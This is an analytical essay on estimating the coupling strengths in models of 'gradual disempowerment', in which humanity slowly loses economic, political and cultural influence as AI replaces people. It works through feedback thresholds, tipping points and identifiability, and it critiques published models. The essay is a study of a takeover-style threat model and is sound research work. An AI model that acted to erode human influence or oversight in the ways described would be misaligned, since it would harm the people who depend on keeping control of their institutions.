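# Estimating how strongly economic, political and cultural influence are linked when AI changes society without precedent

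## What has to be estimated and why past data fall short

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its societies bit by bit as AI systems take over work and decisions that used to need people. This could happen without a coup or a hostile AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the hypothesis for the economy, politics and culture, and argues that a loss of human influence in any of these domains could cause further losses in the others. How bad the result would be depends on how strong these links are. Nobody has measured them under anything close to full automation, because full automation hasn't happened. Modellers have to choose values for the links from data, past cases, expert judgment or theory, a process called calibration.

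The argument is that societies serve people partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly as a by-product of depending on them. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so they can't treat them too badly. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, so firms make what workers want. Ideas also need people to hold them, and ideas that ruin those people tend to disappear with them. If machines can fill all these roles more cheaply, societies will stop depending on people, who will then lose much of the protection this dependence gave them.

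A natural reply is that the domains keep each other in check, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the links between domains carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence, and their historical examples cover all six directions:

- **Economy to politics:** the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway state policy.
- **Economy to culture:** the same campaign worked on public attitudes.
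- **Culture to politics:** cultural narratives justified discrimination that the law required.
- **Culture to economy:** such narratives also kept economic discrimination going.
- **Politics to economy:** states have taxed their citizens to their harm, or simply seized what they owned.
- **Politics to culture:** the same states used their control over information to make the seizures look legitimate.

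These cases show that the six links exist and that each can work against ordinary people. They don't show how strong any link is, and none of them involved AI.

### A model with three domains

The argument is simple enough to write as a small model. Let E, P and C stand for the economy, politics and culture, and let y_i be the share of human influence that people have lost in domain i, so that 0 means they have lost nothing and 1 means they have nothing left. Then:

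dy_i/dt = u_i − r·y_i + Σ_j k_ij·y_j

The left side is how fast the loss in domain i grows per year. The first term on the right, u_i, is the push from AI in that domain alone, for instance from firms replacing staff. The second term is recovery, the fraction r of its losses that society wins back each year through regulation, strikes, voter backlash and other reactions, together called balancing feedback. The last term adds up the spillover from the other two domains, where k_ij is how much a complete loss in domain j would add to the loss in domain i in one year. The tobacco lobby's influence on policy falls under k_PE, the effect of an economic loss on politics.

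Political modellers have used the same components. *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026) includes a term for the natural loss of political power through elections and turnover, which corresponds to r, and a coupling parameter that converts corruption into power, which corresponds to k. By design, that model omits the return path from power to corruption. The argument here is about return paths, so they have to be included.

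Dividing by r makes the numbers easier to interpret. The **direct pressure**, p_i = u_i/r, is the loss that AI would eventually cause in domain i if the other domains did not react. The **coupling strength**, g_ij = k_ij/r, measures how much a loss in domain j adds to the loss in domain i, relative to how fast domain i recovers. When the losses stop changing, they satisfy y_i = p_i + Σ_j g_ij·y_j. Calibrating even this toy model requires ten numbers: three pushes, six links and a recovery rate.

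The model is linear, so the tenth percentage point of loss has the same effect as the ninetieth. Linearity also lets y_i rise past 1, which is meaningless, so the user has to cap it by hand. The model also has no tipping point within a single domain. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) links elements that each have two stable states, and once an element has jumped to the upper state, returning the pressure to its old level may not bring it back down. In the running model, as long as the couplings are weak, every loss is eventually reversed when the pressure stops. It therefore can't represent a society that fails to recover from a moderate shock.

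Assuming equal recovery rates is a milder simplification. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) makes a similar assumption, giving both of its coupled elements the same intrinsic time scale. If each domain had its own r_i, the formula for the final losses would keep its form, with r_i in place of r, but the timing would change. A labour market might recover in a few years and a constitution in a few decades, so a model with one r cannot be used to predict which domain gives way first.

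The assumption that couplings stay constant is harder to defend. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026), which infers links between societal systems from observed data, treats those links as tendencies whose effects depend on the political and institutional setting. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect such dependence when AI changes society. If a government responds to lost wages by handing out AI-generated wealth, household incomes recover but now depend on the state's goodwill, which gives the state leverage over its citizens. In the model's terms, the policy lowers u_E but raises k_EP.

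Representing culture with a single average, y_C, can also mislead, because it ignores differences between people. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) compares averaged equations for human capability under AI use with a simulation of separate individuals. It finds that the averaged equations overstate the loss because they treat everyone as identical, whereas in the simulation some people keep high capability while others' collapses.

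### Mild or runaway reinforcement

Kulveit and colleagues write that effects across domains "may be mutually reinforcing". That description fits very different futures, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose r is 0.2 a year and u is 0.02 a year in every domain, so that direct pressure alone would produce a loss that settles at 10 percent. Every domain starts with zero loss, all six links have the same strength, and only that strength is varied.

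| k (per year) | g | Loss after 3 years | Loss after 30 years | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 5.7% | 35% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 6.4% | 100% | 100%, reached in year 28 |

The domains reinforce one another in every row. In the first row, the links raise the final loss from 10 percent to 12.5 percent, an amplification factor (final loss divided by the loss from direct pressure alone) of 1.25. In the second row, the factor is 5. In the third, the links are strong enough for feedback to sustain itself, so the loss grows until it reaches the ceiling. After three years, however, the losses in all the rows are within two percentage points of each other.

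Later writers have often interpreted the feedback as runaway. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a loop in which misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, then misaligned economic regulation, then faster AI adoption and a more misaligned culture. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* generalises from cases such as HIV, which destroys the immune system that fights it. But a closed loop does not necessarily run away. The first row of the table includes all of these loops, and they add only two and a half points.

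Some links may dampen a change rather than amplify it. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, characterise the conditions under which culture and institutions complement each other, which amplifies a change, or substitute for each other, which dampens it. In the running model, dampening means a negative g. An economist therefore has to estimate the sign of k_PC as well as its size.

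The paper's critics also ask about the missing strengths. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, asks whether competition between firms and states would really outweigh aligned AI, formal political power and human wealth, and finds the discussion too abstract to tell. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. This slightly overstates the problem, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances and argue that they can backfire. But they don't estimate how much backlash would remain after the backfiring, and the whole table depends on that amount. Jedlička also expects people to mobilise against AI because of what they think is coming. The term r·y_i can't capture this because it stays at zero until people have lost something.

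### Three ways of having no data

The complaint that there is "no data" on these couplings runs together three separate problems.

**Nobody has observed the relevant range of automation.** The share of US GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a sign of how much the economy still depends on people. Past machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to humans. A statistician can estimate how politics responds when the labour share moves by a few percentage points, but using that estimate to predict what happens when the share nears zero assumes that the relationship stays linear far outside the range any country has experienced. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, and argue that people easily overlook the protection they get from being needed because "we have never seen its absence".

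**The variables themselves are poorly measured.** Even perfect records of the past would not include a direct measure of human influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1, much like 1 − y_i, but presents it as conceptual shorthand and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. The economy looks like the easiest domain to measure, but even there the result can depend on the measure chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the human share of all labour income, including what AI labour earns. Under full automation that share goes to zero, so y_E goes to 1. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems own nothing, all income flows to human owners of capital, so the human share of total income doesn't fall. By that measure, y_E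 for the same economy stays at 0, though a small minority may hold nearly all of the human influence.

Studies of individual AI users can't simply replace the missing data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with language models, and distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A user who lets a chatbot settle a personal question has given something up, but there is no agreed way to convert that loss into points of y_C.

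**There is only one global case.** A medical trial compares many patients, but researchers have no second world economy without automation to compare with ours. They can compare countries, but these are not independent cases. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes, which would give researchers some variation to work with. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that forgoes AI to protect its citizens' influence may lose ground to countries that don't. If so, its later troubles partly reflect what its rivals did, and comparing it with them would misstate the effect of automation at home.

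Better surveys and statistics would help with the measurement problem, but they would not provide a second world for comparison or data on levels of automation that no one has observed.

### Uncertainty about numbers and about equations

Not knowing whether g is 0.1 or 0.6 is uncertainty about a parameter, and the standard way to express it is a **prior**, a probability distribution over the possible values before new evidence. Updating the prior on the evidence gives a new distribution, the **posterior**. For example, suppose an analyst considers g = 0.1 and g = 0.6 equally likely, waits three years and measures a loss of 6 percent, with a typical measurement error of three percentage points. In the table above, the predicted loss is 6.4 percent for the runaway value, g = 0.6, and 4.8 percent for the mild value, g = 0.1. The measurement slightly favours the runaway value, raising its probability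 from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

Varying the parameters doesn't test whether the equation itself is right. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models human decision-making capacity as eroding at one rate when institutions delegate to AI and at another when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets the rates at 8 and 9 percent a year, citing research on organisations and skills, and then tries slower and faster values. The loss becomes irreversible after 40 to 50 years at the slowest rates and after 8 to 12 at the fastest. All three scenarios end in irreversible loss, which Sahoo reads as a sign of robustness. But the equation multiplies capacity each year by one minus the two kinds of loss and has no term that adds any back, so no choice of positive rates could have produced a recovery. The agreement among the scenarios is therefore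 weak evidence that recovery is impossible.

The rates need care as well. One source given for monthly skill decay is a paper entitled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

A more demanding test is to change the equations and check whether the result still holds. Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, did this for HANDY, a model of how elites, commoners and the natural environment interact. They first showed that the population crashes for every choice of parameters that makes the society elite-dominated. Then they replaced the equations with a set of qualitative conditions and proved that collapse still follows. The result therefore doesn't depend on HANDY's specific equations, but it applies to a real society only if that society meets the conditions.

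When the dispute goes further than this, and the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, they face **deep uncertainty**. AI-driven social change meets all three conditions. Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about which feedbacks belong in the model, and therefore about the odds of a runaway. The value of the outcomes is also disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome, in which case some of what y_i counts as loss would not be a loss to anyone. An analyst can still write down a prior, but the other parties need not share it.

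Estimation therefore begins with the threshold, because an estimate too rough for a forecast may still show which side of it the world is on. The next step is to determine which couplings researchers can estimate from existing data. For the rest, they turn to historical analogues, check whether relationships from before AI would still hold once AI changes society, estimate how easily AI replaces labour, and ask experts. Climate economists faced a similar gap when they had to estimate damages at temperatures nobody had lived through. Simulations can then rule out values that conflict with the evidence, and sensitivity analysis can identify the assumptions that most affect the result. Governments will have to choose policies before this work is finished, as they did with the early COVID-19 models, and revise their estimates of the couplings as evidence arrives.

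## Finding the point at which the feedback becomes self-sustaining

In the running model, feedback becomes self-sustaining when each round of losses is at least as large as the one before. Suppose all six links have the same strength g, and every domain has just lost one percentage point. Each domain then loses another g points through its link from each of the other two, so the second round adds 2g points to its loss. The third round adds (2g)² points, the fourth (2g)³, and so on. When g is below 0.5, the rounds shrink and sum to 1/(1 − 2g), which is the amplification factor. At g = 0.4, for example, the rounds are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and they add up to 5 points. The critical value of g is 0.5, where every round is as large as the one before and the total grows without limit.

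Real links won't all be equally strong. In the general case, solving the three equations y_i = p_i + Σ_j g_ij·y_j puts the same denominator, 1 − L, under all three final losses. L is the **loop gain**:

L = g_EP·g_PE + g_EC·g_CE + g_PC·g_CP + g_EP·g_PC·g_CE + g_EC·g_CP·g_PE

Each of the first three products represents a loop between two domains, and the last two represent the loop through all three, one in each direction. If no link is negative, losses level off when L is below 1 and grow until they reach the ceiling when L is 1 or more. If some links are strongly negative, losses can swing back and forth by growing amounts even when L is below 1. When every link equals g, L is 3g² + 2g³, which reaches 1 at g = 0.5, as expected.

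Here are some illustrative results for a direct pressure of 0.08, meaning that AI alone would cost each domain 8 percent of its human influence:

| g | L | Amplification factor | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.79 | 10 | 0.80 |

The last increase in g, from 0.4 to 0.45, causes as much loss as all the earlier increases combined. The loss becomes total at g = 0.46, which is still below the point at which the feedback sustains itself, so being slightly below that point offers little protection.

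L can also be low while a single domain suffers large losses. Suppose economic losses affect politics with a strength of 3 and nothing feeds back from politics or culture. Politics then loses 32 percent instead of 8, but L is zero because it measures only feedback. An economist who has measured only the economy's effect on politics therefore can't yet tell which side of the threshold a society is on. If that effect has a strength of 2, a return effect of 0.5 is enough for a runaway between those two domains alone.

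*Memetic Capture* describes runaway feedback as a single circle, from culture to politics to the economy and back to culture. If those three links were the only ones, L would be their product, and each would need a strength of about 1 for the circle to sustain itself. At 0.5 each, the critical value when all six links operate, the single circle only doubles the loss.

### A small error in g can be a large error in the outcome

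Climate scientists have argued over the same formula, which they apply to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Without feedback, this warming would be about 1.2°C. But warming melts ice, adds water vapour to the air and changes the clouds, which causes more warming. If f is the combined strength of these feedbacks, the eventual warming is 1.2°C/(1 − f), so f corresponds to 2g in the running model.

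Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, asked what happens when scientists know f only roughly. They gave it a symmetric bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of comparisons between climate models. The mean gives a warming of 3.4°C. An f one standard deviation lower gives 2.5°C, and one standard deviation higher gives 5.5°C. Two standard deviations down gives 2.0°C, and two up gives 13°C. The resulting curve for warming has a long upper tail because each equal step towards f = 1 removes a larger proportion of the remaining denominator. They point out that uncertainty in the gain (their word for the amplification factor) grows roughly with the square of the gain.

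The running model behaves the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts g at 0.325 with a standard deviation of 0.065, and p is again 0.08. The central estimate gives a loss of 23 percent. Lowering or raising g by one standard deviation gives a loss of 17 or 36 percent, and by two, 13 or 89 percent. If the analyst averages over the whole bell curve and caps losses at 100 percent, the expected loss is about 28 percent, so using only the best guess for g understates the expected loss.

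Roe and Baker also concluded that learning more about the individual feedbacks would hardly narrow the range of possible warming, but this doesn't hold up well. If it did, and carried over to AI, calibrating the couplings would be close to pointless. In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) accept the amplification but attribute the conclusion to how Roe and Baker measured uncertainty. Roe and Baker used the standard deviation for f, but the probability of landing between 4.5 and 8°C for the warming. That probability stays almost flat, at 0.18 to 0.20, as the standard deviation of f goes from 0.10 to 0.20. But it is a poor measure of width, since it is zero for a very narrow curve and falls back towards zero for a very wide one. With an ordinary measure such as the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the distribution),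 Hannart and colleagues find that the spread in warming shrinks roughly in proportion to the spread in f. In the illustrative example above, the middle half of the outcomes spans 12 percentage points of loss, and halving the standard deviation of g cuts that to 6.

The other objection concerns the formula itself. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, argue that the infinite response at f = 1 comes from treating a curved relationship as a straight line. They keep the next term in the expansion, so that the warming ΔT solves an equation with a squared term:

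((1 − f)/λ₀)·ΔT + a·ΔT² = ΔR

Here ΔR is the change in net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, λ₀ is the sensitivity without feedback, and a measures the curvature. At f = 1 the first term vanishes and the warming is finite, at √(ΔR/a), and it changes smoothly as f passes through 1. Small pushes can still cause large responses, but only near tipping points.

Roe and Baker had anticipated part of this in their 2007 paper. They estimated that the curvature in two known feedbacks was equivalent to lowering f by only 0.01 to 0.02, and that removing the lopsidedness would take an effect about 25 times as large. Zaliapin and Ghil reply that this calculation replaces the squared term with a linear one. Roe and Baker (2011) defended their derivation in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) argued in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment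 on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* that prediction needs both linear and nonlinear methods.

The size of the curvature is an empirical matter for the climate, but some curvature is certain for human influence because nobody can lose more than all of it. The straight-line formula is a reasonable guide to small losses and to the point at which losses start to accelerate, but a bad guide to how large they eventually become.

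### Losses that outlast their cause

The following equation builds in a limit, at the price of merging the three domains into a single loss y:

dy/dt = u − y + m·y²/(y² + 0.16)

Time is measured in recovery times, so the recovery coefficient is 1 and u is the direct pressure. The last term is the feedback, which is very weak at first, reaches half its maximum strength m when the loss is 0.4, and then levels off (**saturation**). One argument for the slow start is that a lobby with a little extra money can't rewrite the rules, but one with a lot can. Both the numbers and the shape of the feedback are illustrative.

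If the loss starts at zero and the pressure is 0.06, the loss settles near 0.11 when m = 0.7 and near 0.63 when m = 0.8. Strengthening the feedback by a seventh therefore makes the final loss about six times as large.

This happens because the equation has three resting points when m = 0.7, at losses of 0.11, 0.20 and 0.45. The outer two are stable. The middle one is a threshold, so a loss just below 0.20 shrinks back to 0.11 and a loss just above it grows to 0.45. As m increases, the low resting point and the threshold move towards each other. When m reaches about 0.73, they meet at a loss of about 0.14 and then disappear. This is a **saddle-node bifurcation**, the most common kind of tipping point. A bifurcation is any parameter value at which the number or stability of a system's long-run states changes. Once the low resting point is gone, a society that starts with no loss drifts up to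 the high one.

At the merger, one extra point of loss produces exactly one extra point of feedback. This is the same condition, L = 1, but applied at the current level of loss instead of at every level. The feedback can therefore be far below the critical strength today and reach it later, even if m stays the same. At a loss of 5 percent, the feedback adds 1.1 points per recovery time if m is 0.7 and 1.2 points if m is 0.8. This difference would be hard to detect statistically, although the two values of m lead to very different societies.

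Once a small loss has tipped into a large one, lowering the pressure u back to the tipping point doesn't reverse it. For three values of m, the table gives the pressure at which the loss tips and the lower pressure at which it tips back.

| m | Tips up at u = | Tips back at u = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| 0.80 | 0.054 | below 0 |

At m = 0.75, a government that let the pressure rise past 0.058 would have to cut it by more than half to undo the damage. At m = 0.8, even removing the pressure entirely isn't enough. The loss falls to 0.40 and stays there, because the feedback alone can hold it at that level. Reducing it further requires a negative u, meaning an active effort to restore human influence. This dependence on history is **hysteresis**, and it requires fairly strong feedback. Below m ≈ 0.62, there is only one resting point for each level of pressure,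 and the loss rises and falls smoothly with the pressure. Which side of such a value m is on can affect whether a delay only postpones a good outcome or prevents it, and therefore which policy looks best.

Two recent models find saddle-node bifurcations in human skills, which would matter for the running model because it assumes that no single domain can tip by itself. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, treats the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems as a stock, z, that people maintain by exploring and lose when AI does the exploring for them:

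dz/dt = η·s·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ·(1 − s)·z

Here s is the amount of exploration, η is the rate at which exploration builds capacity, and ρ is the rate at which capacity decays without it. When γ is above 1, rebuilding a weak capacity is disproportionately hard because the mentors and routines are gone too. Battu derives the level of exploration below which the high-capacity state disappears. For γ = 2, this threshold is 4ρ/(η + 4ρ). With η = 4 and ρ = 1, it is 0.50, which corresponds to an AI intensity of about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

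A closed formula like this is convenient because it shows which quantities someone would have to measure. But Battu makes clear that the values are illustrative, and the tipping point comes from assuming that γ is above 1. If γ is between 0 and 1, capacity recovers smoothly. The trap may also be harder to fall into than the word "hysteresis" suggests. With the same values and AI use back at zero, the threshold for recovery is a capacity of about 0.05, so people would have to lose around 95 percent of the maximum before withdrawing the AI failed to restore their capacity.

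*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge as linked abilities that support each other. In the model, AI can weaken the link in either direction. If the maximum weakening of the link from reasoning to knowledge is 1.5 times its original strength, the stable state disappears once the part of machine capability that doesn't depend on people reaches 11.98 on the model's scale. A tipping point first appears when the maximum weakening of this link is 1.23 times its original strength, compared with 2.6 times for the link from knowledge to reasoning. Jolakoski and colleagues varied these effects systematically and did not fit them to data, and the threshold also depends on how much knowledge people are assumed to gain independently of reasoning. Recovery from small disturbances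 slows as the tipping point approaches, so slow recovery is a possible warning sign.

### When the model leaves out a brake

All of these thresholds assume that the model includes every reaction that pushes a loss back. Suppose an analyst estimates that g is 0.55 in the three-domain model, which makes L 1.24 and leads to a forecast of a runaway loss. But the analyst measured the recovery rate r in calm years and missed a movement against automation that raises r by 30 percent once it gets going. Since g and p are both relative to r, the true g is 0.42 and the true direct pressure p is 0.062 instead of 0.08. The loss settles at 40 percent, which is bad but not a runaway, even though nothing about AI or the links between the domains has changed.

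Now suppose that the movement works through elections and lawsuits, so that its strength fades in proportion to the influence people have already lost. Measured against the original recovery rate, the equation becomes:

dy/dt = 0.08 − y + 1.1·y − 0.3·y·(1 − y)

The right side is positive at every level of loss, so the loss runs away again. If the direct pressure were below about 0.033, the fading backlash would hold a small loss steady. The conclusion has therefore changed twice, depending first on whether a backlash exists and then on whether it persists as losses grow. Kulveit and colleagues and their critic Jedlička disagree about roughly these questions, and even a precise estimate of the six links can't settle them.

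### Checking a published threshold

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, offers one of the few attempts to put numbers on a feedback of this kind. It is a stress test, an exercise that asks what would happen under severe but conceivable conditions, and it stays within the economy. The central variable is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Firms replace workers with AI, so workers have less to spend, so demand weakens and squeezes profits, and firms respond by replacing more workers. The balancing feedback is the creation of new tasks for people. In symbols, the labour share changes at the rate

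−d·f − β·π + ρ

where d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms actually automate, f is direct substitution, π is the squeeze on profits, and ρ is the creation of new tasks. The coefficient β is the strength of the feedback, and Chen sets it at 0.30, to match the speed at which the labour share fell in past episodes of rapid automation.

Chen then drew 2,000 random combinations of all the parameters. In the median draw, new tasks absorb the displaced workers. In about 14 percent of draws, demand falls short by more than 30 percent, which Chen classes as a crisis. Roe and Baker's argument implies this kind of long tail. But the 14 percent is a share of the draws, so it depends on the ranges Chen chose for the parameters.

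Chen also compares the model with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Chen reports as a gain of 0.7 to 1.6 percent of GDP over a decade. The model gives a similarly modest result if β goes to zero, AI capability grows by no more than 5 percent a year, and the model omits high earners' share of total consumption. This result requires all three conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

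The threshold itself has problems. To find out whether a steady labour share is stable, Chen works out how quickly a small deviation from it grows or shrinks. The printed rate, or eigenvalue, is

λ = −[d·f′ − ρ′ + β·c̄]

where f′ is the sensitivity of substitution to the growth of AI capability, ρ′ is the response of task creation, and c̄ is the fraction of labour income that workers spend. A negative λ means that deviations die out. According to this formula, more substitution and stronger feedback both make λ more negative, and so make the economy *more* stable. Chen's text draws the opposite conclusion, that stability requires d·f′ not to be too large relative to ρ′ + β·c̄. The two can't both be right. With Chen's values (d = 0.80, f′ = 0.15, β = 0.30, c̄ = 0.85, and a negligible ρ′) λ is about −0.37, so the formula makes the economy stable in every scenario.

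The error is probably in the sign of the demand term. A lower labour share reduces demand, which reduces profits and lowers the labour share again. If firms' expectations stay fixed, this feedback should push the economy away from its steady state, but in the printed equation it pulls the economy back.

Chen's equation 9 gives the growth rate of AI capability above which displacement becomes explosive. Leaving aside new tasks, it is

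g_A* = f′·(1 − β·c̄)/(β·c̄)

Here g_A is a growth rate, unrelated to the coupling strength g. Chen obtains this equation by setting λ to zero, but setting the printed λ to zero doesn't produce it. If we accept the equation anyway, the paper's values give a threshold of about 0.44, and new tasks raise it slightly. The scenario that Chen presents as explosive has a growth rate of 0.40, which is below the threshold, though raising β from 0.30 to just over 0.32 would close the gap. The "rapid" scenario is much further below, at 0.20, yet Chen reports that its labour share collapses towards zero without a policy response.

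The simulations may still be right, because they may follow the equation for the labour share directly, without using the faulty threshold. But it is unclear how much the feedback drives their results. Suppose that direct substitution is proportional to the growth rate of AI, which fits Chen's remark that new tasks roughly balance displacement at a growth rate of 0.05. Then, with a growth rate of 0.20 and the feedback switched off (β = 0), a rough calculation has the labour share falling by around 30 percent in a decade. Chen reports declines of 20 to 40 percent for that scenario with the feedback switched on. Similarly, Chen's sensitivity analysis finds that the growth rate of AI and the creation of new tasks are the main influences on the depth of the crisis. Repeating the 2,000 draws with β at zero would show how many of the crises occur without the feedback.

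## Working out which couplings the available data can reveal

A parameter is **identifiable** if the available data can determine its value. It lacks **practical identifiability** if the data are too few or too noisy, in which case more data will help. It lacks **structural identifiability** if several values would fit even a perfect, endless record equally well, in which case more data of the same kind won't help.

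### What a perfect record leaves open

Take the running model with only the economy and politics, and let AI put direct pressure on the economy alone. The final economic loss is

y_E = p_E/(1 − g_EP·g_PE)

Suppose economic losses affect politics with a strength of 0.8 (g_PE) and political losses affect the economy with a strength of 0.2 (g_EP). Their product is 0.16, so the amplification factor is 1/0.84, or 1.19. If both couplings are 0.4, the product and the factor are the same. The year-by-year path of the loss also depends only on the product, so an economist with perfect economic data could work out the product but not the two couplings.

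A political time series distinguishes the two cases. If p_E is 10 percent, the economy loses 11.9 percent in both, but politics loses 9.5 percent when g_PE is 0.8 and 4.8 percent when it is 0.4.

Pharmacologists have a similar problem when they follow a drug through the body with linear compartment models, in which each compartment is an organ or tissue. In *Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models*, Meshkat, Sullivant and Eisenberg (2014) start from models whose input (where the drug enters) and output (where the doctor measures it) are in the same compartment. Only each compartment's total outflow and the products of rates around closed loops are identifiable in these models. The paper also shows how adding inputs or outputs in other compartments can make the separate rates identifiable. Bortner and Meshkat (2020), in *Identifiable paths and cycles in linear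 compartmental models*, describe models in which the products of rates along paths from an input to an output are identifiable too. In the example above, the path from the economy to politics has one link, so a political series gives g_PE, and dividing the loop product by g_PE gives g_EP.

The threshold depends on the loop gain L, which is made up entirely of closed loops. So in the three-domain model, a perfect record of the economy alone is usually enough to work out L, though not the six separate links.

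The exception is the symmetric case used in the earlier examples. When every domain has the same push and every link the same strength, each loss follows dy/dt = u − (r − 2k)·y, so even perfect data on all three domains can determine only the difference r − 2k, not r and k separately. With u at 0.02 a year, a recovery rate of 0.2 with links of 0.08 produces the same losses in every year as a recovery rate of 0.1 with links of 0.03, although L is 0.61 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

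Political influence also has no agreed unit. If an index tracks y_P only up to an unknown factor, then doubling the assumed factor halves the estimate of g_PE and doubles that of g_EP, and the model fits the data equally well. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) note in *On structural and practical identifiability* that biologists often work with such relative measurements and have to estimate the scaling factors along with the other parameters. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the two couplings, so the unknown factor doesn't affect the estimate of L.

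A researcher who wants to estimate each coupling separately should measure a second domain before refining the data on the first, and should try to tie the political index to an absolute scale. Looking for shocks that affect only one domain also helps. For example, if a government automated its own offices while private employment stayed the same, that would be close to an extra input.

### How much the data at hand can pin down

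Real readings have errors. Suppose both couplings are in fact 0.4, the analyst knows that p_E is 10 percent, and there is one reading of each final loss, with a standard error of one percentage point. (All these numbers are illustrative.) The usual first check is the **Fisher information matrix**, a table with one row and one column for each unknown parameter. Its entry for parameters a and b is

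I_ab = Σ_i (1/σ_i²)·(∂y_i/∂a)·(∂y_i/∂b)

The analyst calculates the sensitivity of each predicted reading y_i to a small change in each parameter. For each pair of parameters, the analyst multiplies the two sensitivities, divides by the squared measurement error σ_i², and sums over the readings. Here, raising either coupling by 0.01 raises the predicted economic loss by about 0.06 percentage points.

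Each **eigenvector** of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its **eigenvalue** measures how tightly the data constrain that combination. The combination's standard error is one divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. With the economic reading alone, the eigenvalues are 64 and 0. The eigenvalue of 64 corresponds to raising both couplings together, which the analyst would notice, and gives a standard error of 0.12. The eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to raising one coupling and lowering the other by the same small amount, which leaves the predicted reading unchanged. Adding the political reading raises the eigenvalues to 252 and 18. Both couplings are now identifiable, but the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.09 for g_PE and 0.23 for g_EP.

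These figures rely on a straight-line approximation around the best fit. The **profile likelihood** avoids this by refitting the model many times:

1. Fix one parameter, say g_EP, at a chosen value.
2. Adjust all the other unknown parameters until the model fits the data as well as it can.
3. Record the remaining misfit, which is the sum of the squared errors after dividing each error by its measurement error.
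4. Repeat for other values of g_EP and plot the misfit against them.

The 95 percent confidence interval contains every value whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest misfit. With the economic reading alone, the plot is flat, because for any positive g_EP some g_PE fits perfectly. With both readings, the plot has a minimum at 0.4, and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.97. The Fisher matrix would have given a symmetric interval from −0.04 to 0.84, whose upper limit is too low. Wieland and colleagues show that Fisher matrix intervals can be too narrow or too wide in biological models, and can even look finite when the data don't limit the value on one side.

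By their definition, a model is practically identifiable with the data at hand if the confidence intervals of all its estimated parameters are finite. Even an interval from 0 to 0.97 meets this requirement, although it leaves open whether political losses affect the economy at all. About 20 independent pairs of readings would bring the standard error of g_EP down to 0.05, but they would not remove any bias in the index. Choosing the readings better may take less effort. Wieland and colleagues suggest running the model with the parameter values along the profile and measuring where its predictions differ most. In the running example, that rules out measuring in the first few years.

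When a model is too complicated for these calculations, modellers can simulate it many times and discard the values that clash with the evidence.

### Loose parameters can still give tight predictions

The two readings are consistent with any g_EP between 0 and 0.97, but they restrict L to between about 0 and 0.28. That range is narrow enough to determine whether feedback between the two domains sustains itself, even though neither coupling is known precisely.

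Many large models behave this way. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 models of processes such as cell division and daily biological rhythms. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the most loosely constrained combination of parameters could vary over a thousand times as far as the most tightly constrained one for the same change in behaviour. They call such models **sloppy**, and they call the tightly constrained combinations "stiff" and the loosely constrained ones "sloppy", though there is no clear gap between the two.

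Their main example is a model of how cells respond to growth factors. It has 48 parameters, which earlier researchers had fitted jointly to data from 14 experiments. Each parameter remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still gave a narrow forecast of how one protein's activity would change over time after the researchers blocked part of the network.

Gutenkunst and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, measuring each parameter separately. Only 24 parameters mattered for the forecast, but a similarly narrow forecast required knowing all 24 to within 25 percent. For about 18 of them, leaving just that one uncertain by a factor of 1,000 made the forecast useless.

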